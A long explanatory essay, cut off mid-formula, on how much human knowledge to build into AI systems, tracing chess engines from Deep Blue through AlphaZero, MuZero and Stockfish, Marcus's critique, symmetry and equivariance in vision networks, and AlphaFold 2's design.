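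The evaluation function scores a position without looking ahead. Experts write a list of features, such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they can move and how safe the king is. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Deep Blue's function had about 8,000 features.

The search tries moves, replies, and so on, and applies the evaluation function at the end of each line. It assumes that each side plays the move best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of this work without changing the result. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering a second. If Black has a reply to the second move that wins a knight, the program can drop that move without looking at Black's other replies.

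Stockfish also used riskier shortcuts that depend on knowledge of chess. In one, it skipped a player's turn. If the position was still very good for that player, it assumed that a real move would be at least as good and searched no further. This assumption fails only in the rare positions where every move would leave the player worse off.

Some programs of the 1990s learned to evaluate chess positions, but they were weak. NeuroChess (1995) trained a neural network on 175 handcrafted features. Silver and colleagues report that it won 13% of its games against the conventional program GnuChess. This supports Nielsen's guess that a self-taught program would have been no match for Deep Blue.

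### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Deep Blue's design did not carry over to Go. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function, because the value of a stone depends on the pattern around it. AlphaGo learned its evaluation instead. DeepMind trained one network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from human games, improved it by playing it against earlier versions of itself, and trained a second network to predict the winner. The networks also received some handcrafted features, such as whether a move would capture stones in a "ladder", a standard sequence of forced moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

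AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its input was the position of the stones over the last eight moves and the colour to play. The designers still used Go's symmetry. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the rules, so each position has eight equivalent versions, and the training program added all eight to the data. During play, the search also rotated or reflected each position at random before the network evaluated it.

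AlphaZero dropped this because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack Go's symmetry. It used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise that makes it try unusual moves. DeepMind scaled that noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

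### How self-play works

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a vector **p** of move probabilities and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights are random at first.

To choose a move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations, a procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value *Q* of every move on the way there. At each step the simulation follows the move with the highest score

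*Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have already followed it, and *T* is the total for all moves from that position. (The full formula has another term, which matters only after thousands of simulations.)

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with two legal moves. The first move was tried in 80 of them and has an average value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.7, so its score is 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.66. The second was tried in 20 and has an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so its score is 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68. The next simulation follows the second move, even though the first has the higher average value, because the program has explored the second much less.

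After the last simulation, the program turns the number of visits to each move into probabilities, **π**, and picks its move in those proportions. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training program adjusts the weights θ by gradient descent to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network estimated 0.1 and the player won, this term is 0.81. The second term multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the second term is 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.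 The last term keeps the weights small.

Tree search therefore both chooses the moves and provides a training target for the network. This target is better than the network's own first guess because the search has looked ahead. Training on it improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. The result *z* keeps this loop tied to the actual game, since it comes from the rules and not from the network.

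### Training scale and match results

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks, to generate games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour nonstop would need about 5,000 years to play that many. A program that has the rules of chess can generate as much training data as its owner can pay to compute, whereas speech researchers needed people to transcribe recordings.

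AlphaZero then played matches of 100 games at one minute per move:

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days of training (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess match was not quite fair, because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind later gave Stockfish more memory and a normal tournament time limit, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

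AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero made up for a search almost 900 times smaller by evaluating positions more accurately. Silver and colleagues offered an explanation for why Monte Carlo tree search suited a neural network when earlier chess programs had done better with alpha-beta. A network's evaluation of a position is sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta looks for the best line, so it can pass a single large error up to the current move, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions and the errors tend to cancel out.

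### Marcus's objection

DeepMind called its article on AlphaGo Zero *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* and wrote that the program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus objected that the designers had given AlphaGo Zero tree search, convolutional layers, a representation of the board, and the rules and symmetries of Go. In his formula, none of *a*, *r* and *k* was zero. The designers also knew the game well, and one of them, Fan Hui, was a European Go champion. Marcus concluded that AlphaGo shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

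Silver and colleagues published a list of the domain knowledge in AlphaZero, which includes the rules, the grid structure of the board and the typical number of legal moves. Both sides accepted that this knowledge was built in, but they disagreed about how much it contributed. Marcus compared AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which learned from the pixels and the score and had neither rules nor tree search. He assumed that the Atari program could not have learned to play Go as well as AlphaGo, which is plausible. He also suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried this and not reported the failure.

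Some of the items seem to have mattered little. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries and still beat AlphaGo Zero, although the two programs differed in other ways too. When DeepMind replaced the grid of possible chess moves with a plain list, the program trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong. Convolution worked in chess, although it suits chess less well than Go. In Go, the same pattern means much the same thing almost anywhere on the board, while in chess a queen can cross the whole board and pawns move differently on different ranks.

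DeepMind had no such result for tree search. Marcus found it ironic that DeepMind, with its vast resources, could not do without trees either, since nativists had long argued that children need innate machinery for tree structures to learn language. The parallel is weak, because the tree in AlphaZero contains possible continuations of a game, whereas a linguist's tree shows how words group into phrases, and a program could need one without needing the other.

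Marcus's argument about scope was stronger. Each trained AlphaZero could play only one game on one size of board, while a person who knows Go can play on a smaller board or try to lose on purpose. He accepted that DeepMind's approach of starting with a working program and removing as much built-in structure as possible was reasonable. But the minimal structure needed for board games may not be enough for other tasks.

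### MuZero's learned model

The rules were the most game-specific item on Marcus's list, and DeepMind removed most of them next. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that used a model it had learned for all three tasks instead.

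MuZero consists of three learned functions. The first turns the observed board into an array of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state. The third estimates move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a position. The search runs entirely on hidden states, so MuZero evaluates sequences of moves without computing the boards they would lead to. During training, the program follows five moves of a recorded game and adjusts all three functions together, so that their predictions match the search probabilities and the result. Training does not require a hidden state to resemble a board. MuZero soon stops predicting illegal moves, because they never occur in the games it learns from.

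MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly better at Go, with a smaller network. At Go, its learned model was as good as the real rules even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The same algorithm learned 57 Atari games and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. Marcus had written that to cover both board games and video games, DeepMind would probably need more innate machinery than either of its systems had. MuZero covered both with less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero, though it needed tree search, which the original Atari program lacked.

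Much was still built into MuZero. Programmers wrote the tree search, and convolutional layers processed the board as a grid. MuZero received a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not for the later positions in its search. The encoding of moves reflected the rules of chess, with separate inputs for promotion to a queen, knight, bishop or rook. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave MuZero the last 100 chess positions, where AlphaZero had used eight, so that it could predict draws correctly. That choice relied on their knowledge of the rules about draws. An outside program enforced the rules and reported the result of every game.

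The researchers also measured how much tree search contributes in video games. They trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard reinforcement learning method and no search, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Once training is over, however, search adds little in most Atari games, and MuZero plays well by taking the action its network ranks highest. In Go, more search keeps making it stronger. Marcus was therefore right that search matters, but how much depends on the game.

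MuZero scored zero on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after training on 20 billion frames of the game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A human tester scored 4,753. A player must do many things correctly before getting any points, so a program that starts with random moves has almost no rewards to learn from.

### Chess without search

DeepMind also removed the search, at least during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to estimate a player's chance of winning after each legal move. The model plays the move with the highest estimate. Its input is a string of 77 characters describing the position, so the network has no convolution or built-in grid and must learn which squares are next to each other. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website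 Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The researchers rule out memorisation because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The transformer's training labels came from Stockfish, which weakens what seems to be an answer to most of Marcus's list. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would take a single processor about 24 years. The network therefore learned from distilled data, meaning examples that another program produced, in this case by searching. Stockfish's own network had learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics, so the transformer indirectly contains some human knowledge.

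The transformer was also weaker than the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, with a rating of 2299 Elo points against Stockfish's 2711 in a tournament between programs. (A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%.) AlphaZero's value network was rated 1992 without search and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that builds on AlphaZero's design, the same two ratings were 2418 and 2858. Search thus added more than 400 points to both programs' ratings, and Leela's network without search was stronger than the transformer even though it had learned from self-play.

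Leela's developers have since also moved from convolution to transformers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows that their model can recognise a fortress, a position in which the weaker side cannot lose if it maintains its defence, and find the only move that reaches it. Chess programs can therefore do without convolution, but Marcus's claim was about Go. He said he would be astonished if a Go program did as well without convolution, or something similar, after comparable training.

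### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish's developers instead started with a strong hand-engineered program and kept whatever changes won more games. In August 2020 they added a learned evaluation, a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") first developed for shogi. A chess move changes the position of only one or two pieces, so the program can update the network's first layer with a few additions and subtractions instead of recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor.

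Stockfish's developers announced a gain of more than 80 Elo points from NNUE. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version with the handcrafted evaluation. NNUE overcame a limitation that Silver and colleagues had noted in 2017: alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those using faster handcrafted evaluations.

The first networks learned from Stockfish's own evaluations of millions of positions. These evaluations were the scores Stockfish reached after searching several moves ahead, so a network could become better than the function it learned from. Without searching, it could estimate what the old function needed a search to find, and Stockfish then searched further using those estimates. AlphaZero improves in the same way, except that it started with random weights, while Stockfish started with decades of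 human chess knowledge.

Stockfish kept both its handcrafted and neural-network evaluations for three years. In 2023 the developers deleted the handcrafted one, about a quarter of the program's code, and version 16.1, released in 2024, was the first without it. According to Stockfish's release notes, the networks in version 18, from early 2026, learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Leela had learned from self-play, so Stockfish's networks no longer learn from the old handcrafted evaluation.

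People are nevertheless adding chess knowledge again, this time to the network's input. Version 18 introduced inputs that encode which pieces are under threat. Version 19, which Stockfish (2026) released in September, removed some of these as redundant and added new ones for pairs of pawns. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, partly because of better training. A large network could presumably work out threats from the positions of the pieces, but Stockfish's has to be tiny because the program searches over 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines. With so little computation per position, it helps to supply useful features by hand. This fits LeCun's view that built-in structure helps when resources are limited, and it goes against Sutton's advice only while they stay limited.

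The search is still hand-built. Programmers write the rules for which moves to examine first and which to skip, and volunteers' computers test each change over thousands of games. Evaluation was probably easier to replace because a training program can compare each estimate with a target, whereas the effect of a rule for skipping moves shows up only in the results of many games.

This mixture of learned evaluation and hand-built search has been the most successful design in computer chess for several years. Stockfish won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless 59 points to 41. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, and Leela was runner-up in ten of those seasons. Leela came third in the qualifying division for the 2026 final with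 31 points, behind Stockfish (35) and Reckless (34), according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*.

Stockfish won the first of the twelve titles in July 2020, a month before it adopted NNUE, beating Leela by 23 wins to 16 with a fully handcrafted evaluation. Leela had won two of the four seasons before that, so the two designs were about equally strong. Stockfish's developers replaced the handcrafted evaluation while it was still winning championships, because the learned one was better.

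## Image recognition: how much data a built-in symmetry is worth

Computer vision is the last of Sutton's four examples. As in speech and chess, programs based on hand-designed features gave way to networks that learn their own features. Vision researchers have also measured how much a built-in assumption helps, by training networks with and without it on different amounts of data or computation.

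### SIFT, HOG and AlexNet

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Almost all of these numbers change when the camera turns or the light dims, even if the objects in the scene stay the same. Researchers in the 2000s therefore designed descriptions of small image patches that would change as little as possible. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) presented the best known of these, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). Its descriptions do not depend on the size or rotation of the image and change little with lighting or viewpoint.

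According to *L21 Descriptors*, a set of lecture slides from Colorado State University, the program rescales a patch to 16 by 16 pixels and rotates it so that its dominant edge direction is horizontal. It divides the patch into 16 cells of 4 by 4 pixels and measures the strength and direction of the brightness change at each pixel. For each cell, it adds up the strengths of these changes in each of eight directions, which produces a list of 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. Patches with similar edges in similar places get similar lists.

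In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used grids of such edge counts to find pedestrians, a method that became known as HOG. They tested each design choice and found, for example, that it was important to measure directions finely and positions rather coarsely, and to correct for local contrast. They fed the counts to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Training determined only the weights, and people designed all the earlier steps.

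By 2012, entries to the ImageNet contest, which asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, had added more stages. Oxford's program calculated SIFT features and colour statistics across each image at several scales. It summarised them in a list of about 135,000 numbers, recording how they differed from typical patterns in the training data, and gave this list to a separate support vector machine for each category. In a separate task on dog breeds, a team from Jena located the dogs' heads by searching for three circles arranged in a triangle, for the eyes and nose. The team reported that this did not work on dogs with dark fur.

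AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, was a neural network with 60 million weights that took raw pixel colours as input and had no hand-designed features. It trained for about a week on two graphics processors. The contest counted an answer as wrong if none of a program's five guesses was right. ImageNet (2012) reported an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the best rival, a University of Tokyo team that combined SIFT with similar features. The winning version had trained on additional ImageNet photographs, but a version that used only the supplied data got 16.4%. AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly every category, according to ImageNet's later analysis.

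The training data came from people, like Whisper's transcripts. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports that the contest's 2010 training set had 1.2 million labeled images.

### From convolution to vision transformers

AlexNet's designers removed the features but kept a strong assumption about images, because its first five layers were convolutional. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts. In general, a function *f* is equivariant to a transformation *g* if

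*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

so that transforming the input and then applying *f* gives the same result as applying *f* first. Take a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 into 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, with the 5 marking an edge. If the row moves one pixel to the right and becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, the output becomes 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, which is the old output moved by one pixel. A function is invariant if the output does not change at all, which is what one wants from the final label "cat".

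Networks aren't equivariant to rotation unless someone designs them to be. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives a small example with the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the function to the vector (1, 1) and then rotating the result by a half turn gives (−1, −1), but rotating first and then applying the function gives (0, 0). Convolution doesn't provide equivariance to rotation either. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, therefore had to learn from examples what a tilted dog looks like, whereas Lowe had built invariance to rotation into SIFT. In this respect AlexNet had less built-in structure than the older features, but it also had much more data and computation.

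In 2020 Google researchers dropped most of the remaining structure. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. It applies the same weights to every patch, as a convolution does, but the design does not specify which patches are neighbours, and attention can connect any two of them from the first layer on. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. Researchers at Facebook soon narrowed the gap using ImageNet alone, but they relied on heavy data augmentation and, for their best results, a convolutional network as a teacher. These methods used training to reintroduce some of the structure they had left out of the network.

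Vision transformers still lead in image recognition. Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, is a vision transformer with 7 billion weights that learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. Meta also used it to train smaller networks, including convolutional ones based on ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that borrows several ideas from transformers. According to Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, ConvNeXt is the only design so far that rivals vision transformers while remaining strictly equivariant to shifts. They add that mainstream vision networks rarely build in any other geometric symmetry.

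This history supports LeCun's view that convolution reduces the training needed but is not indispensable. It gives only a rough estimate of how much data convolution saves. The early vision transformers needed at least ten times as much data as ImageNet contained, but they differed from convolutional networks in many ways besides lacking the built-in symmetry.

### Local filters in a fully connected network

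A fully connected network is a harder test of LeCun's claim than a vision transformer, because it does not share weights between patches. It could represent a convolution, but in practice fully connected networks classify photographs worse than convolutional ones and do not develop local filters by themselves. Researchers had obtained such filters only by adding techniques such as removing weights during training. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found conditions under which ordinary gradient descent produces them.

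They generated artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels that looked like random light and dark blobs with sharp edges. The blobs were larger in one class of images than in the other, and a network with 100 hidden units learned to tell the classes apart with more than 98% accuracy. After training, about half of the units had weights near zero outside one small region, while the weights of the rest formed wave patterns across the whole image. In further experiments, such regions were spread over the whole image and had similar shapes, so the network applied roughly the same local filter in many places. These filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

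To find out which property of the images mattered, Ingrosso and Goldt made a second set with the same pairwise pixel correlations as the first but with Gaussian statistics. The mean and pairwise correlations describe a Gaussian distribution completely, and images drawn from one look blurred because a sharp edge is a pattern across many pixels. The network learned this task almost as well, but no unit developed a local filter. Both sets had translation symmetry, so symmetry alone was not enough to produce local filters. Local filters also required images with non-Gaussian, higher-order statistics, which natural photographs have too.

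A simplified model with a single unit identified the statistic more exactly. It is the fourth-order cumulant

Δ*ᵢⱼₖₗ* = ⟨*xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ*⟩ − *CᵢⱼCₖₗ* − *CᵢₖCⱼₗ* − *CᵢₗCⱼₖ*

where *x* stands for pixel values with mean zero, the angle brackets for an average over all images, and *Cᵢⱼ* for ⟨*xᵢxⱼ*⟩. The cumulant measures how much four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply. In the simplest case, all four are the same pixel with variance 1, and the formula becomes ⟨*x*⁴⟩ − 3. For a Gaussian pixel, ⟨*x*⁴⟩ is 3 and the cumulant is zero. For a pixel that is always either fully dark (−1) or fully light (+1), as in an image with very sharp edges, ⟨*x*⁴⟩ is 1 and the cumulant is −2. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the cumulant from the equation for the unit's weights, the filter no longer became local.

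The experiment shows that gradient descent can find something like convolution, but at a high price. One of the networks learned from 40 million images of only 20 by 20 pixels, and the task had just two classes. The images were also unusually favourable, since the researchers had generated them with exact translation symmetry, which photographs lack. (Sparse coding, a different learning method, finds local filters in natural images, a result that matters for theories of the visual cortex.)

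### Colliding objects

A built-in symmetry can save training examples, computation or both. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) measured the two savings separately, using simulations of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. The objects' surfaces are made of triangles, about 5,500 per scene on average. A network receives their positions at two successive moments and predicts their positions at the next. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole scene doesn't change the physics, as long as the direction of gravity turns with it.

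The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one whose layers are equivariant to all these transformations. Both networks also had other built-in structure. They treated the triangles as a set without any order, and in each network, half of the attention operations could only connect triangles of the same object. Both also moved each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved the predictions in preliminary tests. Objects are the first item on Marcus's list of innate machinery, but they were built into both networks, so the comparison measures only the effect of the spatial symmetry.

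In the first experiment, every network was trained with the same amount of computation, while the amount of distinct training data ranged from 2 million triangles to 200 billion. The equivariant transformer's lead was larger when there was less data. Brehmer and colleagues then trained the ordinary transformer with data augmentation, applying a new random transformation to each scene every time it was used. When the network went through a small training set thousands of times, augmentation made it as data-efficient as the equivariant one. When there was enough data that no scene was repeated, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer was still more accurate.

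The second experiment varied the budget between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, with practically unlimited data. The best achievable error *L* fell with the number of operations *C* roughly as

ordinary transformer: *L* = 1.03 / *C*^0.268

equivariant transformer: *L* = 0.14 / *C*^0.236

At 10¹⁶ operations these formulas give errors of 0.000053 for the ordinary transformer and 0.000023 for the equivariant one, and at 10¹⁹ they give 0.0000083 and 0.0000046. The equivariant transformer's error was about half as large at every budget. The ordinary transformer needs 2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13 times as many operations to halve its error, so the built-in symmetry saves a lot of computation.

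These are nominal operations, however, and they can be a poor guide to training time. Brehmer and colleagues calculated them from the number of weights and the amount of data, at 6 operations per weight and token for the ordinary transformer and about 61 for the equivariant one, which uses each weight more often. This calculation ignores how quickly a chip can do the arithmetic. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large matrices, but the equivariant transformer splits its work into many smaller steps, which leaves the processor waiting for instructions part of the time. Two models with the same nominal count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and a gap that large would cancel most of the 13-fold saving.

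The researchers still preferred the nominal count because it does not depend on how well the program is optimised, and they expect it to predict costs best once both designs are fully optimised. That is reasonable for a scientific comparison, but a company choosing a design today pays for processor time. The researchers' largest experiments also used only about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of 2024, so the advantage may not hold at that scale.

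Lippmann and Hamprecht list further drawbacks that an operation count does not measure. Equivariant networks are often harder to train and need more careful tuning, and developers' time may be the scarcest resource in a large project. They also describe a trend towards relaxing or dropping built-in symmetries, especially in molecular modelling, where AlphaFold 3 is the best-known case.

### Quarter turns in photographs

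Hölzl and colleagues made a similar comparison with real images in November 2026. They chose rotations by 90° because these only move the pixels of a square image, while other angles require blending neighbouring pixels. Their network, a modified ConvNeXt, applies each filter in four orientations and keeps the four sets of results separate. When the image is turned by 90°, the sets swap places in a fixed order. The four orientations share their weights, so the network has a sixth as many weights as the ordinary ConvNeXt.

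They trained several versions on nine data sets with between 3,300 and 262,000 images, including pets, aircraft, food and tissue samples. The average accuracies were:

| Network | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt | 57.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary, with quarter-turn augmentation | 49.5% | – |
| Built-in rotation, orientation discarded at the end | 62.5% | – |
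| Built-in rotation, orientation kept | 67.5% | 81.6% |

From scratch, the built-in symmetry was worth 10.26 percentage points on average, and it helped on every data set. The gain was smaller on larger data sets, and the researchers fitted a line to it:

gain = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀ *N*

where *N* is the number of training images. For 10,000 images, log₁₀ *N* is 4 and the predicted gain is 52.74 − 38.88 = 13.86 points. For 100,000 images it is 52.74 − 48.60 = 4.14 points. Each tenfold increase in data thus removes 9.72 points of the advantage, and the line reaches zero at about 267,000 images.

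This break-even point is quite uncertain. The line predicts almost no gain for the largest data set, which had 262,000 images, but the measured gain was 1.8 points. The slope also depends strongly on one data set, of aircraft models, where the gain was 27.87 points. Without it, the slope falls from 9.72 to 6.23, which would put the break-even point higher. The nine data sets also differ in subject and number of categories as well as in size, so training on increasingly large parts of a single data set would be a cleaner test.

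A second comparison, between two transformers that also use convolution, gave a similar average gain of 10.54 points, but only 2.60 on aircraft. Lippmann and Hamprecht also cite work on three-dimensional data that found nearly the opposite pattern, with augmentation more accurate on small data sets and built-in equivariance improving faster as the data grew. They consider blanket advice to always or never build in a symmetry unhelpful.

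After pre-training on ImageNet, which has more than a million images, the network with built-in rotation was 2.84 points behind the ordinary one. Pre-training raised the ordinary network's average by 27 points, far more than the symmetry had, and it helped most on the data sets where the symmetry had helped most. This suggests that the ordinary network had learned from ImageNet much of what was built into the other. The network with built-in rotation may have fallen behind because the symmetry had become a handicap, or because it had far fewer weights and so less room to store what it learned from a million images. Comparing networks with equal numbers of weights would separate the two explanations.

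Built-in rotation equivariance helped most with aircraft images and least with tissue samples, although one might expect it to help most with images that have no right way up. To measure whether images have a right way up, Hölzl and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original images from rotated ones. It did no better than chance on the tissue samples and did best on the aircraft. A likely explanation for the aircraft's larger gain is that edges and corners point in all directions even in an upright photograph, so a filter that has learned a horizontal edge can be reused for a vertical one. The tissue data set was also the largest, which would reduce its gain in any case.

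The version that discarded orientation had the same internal layers as the one that kept it, but was 5 points worse on average. On a data set of indoor and outdoor scenes, it was also 8 points worse than the ordinary ConvNeXt. Discarding orientation builds in the assumption that it never matters, which is false for photographs of rooms and landscapes. LeCun had the risk of such a false assumption in mind when he called structure a "necessary evil".

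The study includes a second example of misleading operation counts. The network with built-in rotation needs 37% fewer operations per image than the ordinary one, but at first it processed fewer than half as many images per second. The two became equally fast only after the researchers reorganised the calculation.

Theory also predicts that, for some simple kinds of learner, a symmetry with *n* transformations reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about *n*, or four for quarter turns. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this with very small neural networks and points in a plane, using symmetries with up to 12 rotations. On Adly's scale, 1 means that the saving grows with *n* as predicted, and 0 means that it does not grow with *n*. The estimate was 1.28, but the more cautious of two uncertainty ranges ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repetition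 with finer steps gave −0.82. No formula can yet reliably predict how much data a symmetry will save. Adly's clearest result was that a network with the wrong symmetry, built from the same number of rotations at slightly wrong angles, needed more data than a network with no built-in symmetry.

### Does augmentation remove human knowledge?

Brehmer's ordinary transformer matched the equivariant one on small training sets only because the researchers knew the symmetry and wrote a program to transform the scenes accordingly. One can object that augmentation only moves human knowledge from the network into the data. Brooks had argued the same about special training images for stop signs.

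In one of Adly's experiments, the difference between the two methods disappeared. The network with built-in symmetry passes every rotated copy of a point through the same small network and averages the outputs. The augmented network did the same during training, but in the test it received only one copy of each point and did worse. When Adly also averaged over the copies in the test, the two networks' results were identical to the last digit, because both programs were then doing the same arithmetic. The only remaining difference was where in the code the rotation was done, and so whether it counted as part of the architecture or the data.

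Augmentation is usually not equivalent to building a symmetry in, because it teaches the symmetry only approximately. Hölzl and colleagues found that the ordinary ConvNeXt gave the same answer for 66% of images after a quarter turn. Augmentation raised this to 90% but lowered the network's accuracy by 7.71 points. They attribute the drop to the network's limited capacity, since it had to learn to recognise everything in four orientations. The test photographs were the right way up, so most of that learning was of no use in the test. By contrast, the symmetry of the colliding objects is exact, and Brehmer's network had thousands of passes through the data to learn it.

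The objection is therefore right that people supply the knowledge, but where they put it matters in practice, because an engineer can change or drop an augmentation without redesigning the network.

A network can also learn a symmetry without augmentation, as Sutton would prefer. Brehmer's ordinary transformer needed none when it had practically unlimited data, because the simulator supplied enough scenes with objects in different positions and orientations. Large collections of photographs similarly show the same kinds of object in many positions. But developers of vision networks rarely rely on varied data alone. AlexNet trained on mirror images and random crops of its photographs, and Hölzl's networks were pre-trained with those as well as altered colours, erased patches and blends of two pictures. DINOv3 depends on augmentation even more, because it is partly trained to produce matching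 outputs for different crops of the same photograph. It needs no labels, but people still decided which changes to a picture should not affect its output.

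## Protein structure prediction, with a parallel in weather forecasting

Built-in structure should help a great deal in predicting the shapes of proteins. The symmetries are exact, as they were for Brehmer's colliding objects, and training examples are scarce because finding even one protein's structure takes laboratory work. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures, had about 175,000 entries in 2021, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). By comparison, AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

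A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 kinds. Most simple proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds into a shape that depends on their sequence, and the program must predict the position of every atom from that sequence. It can't try every possible shape because there are too many. A chain of 100 residues that changed shape at random would take about 10⁵² years to reach the right one. Simulating the forces between atoms has worked only for small proteins of 10 to 80 residues.

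A contest called CASP tests prediction programs every two years on proteins whose structures are not yet public. Its main score, GDT_TS, is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. A prediction that scores 70 has the correct overall shape, and one that scores above 95 is as accurate as an experiment. The best median score on the hardest targets was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score over all targets was 92.4.

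### What DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other organisms, and lines up their sequences so that corresponding residues are in the same column. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. For example, residues 12 and 80 might touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one is positively charged and the other negatively. A mutation that made both positive would push them apart, so evolution tends to remove it unless a second mutation restores the attraction. If their columns keep changing together, the residues are probably close in space, even though 67 others lie between them in the chain.

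The second designed component is a table with an entry for every pair of residues. For a protein of 300 residues, the table has 90,000 entries, each a list of 128 numbers. Training favors numbers that encode how far apart the two residues are.

Distances have to be consistent with each other. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. DeepMind therefore added triangle updates, which revise the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, write the simpler of the two kinds, triangle multiplication, as

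update to *z*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (*W*ₐ*z*ᵢₖ) ⊙ (*W*ᵦ*z*ⱼₖ)

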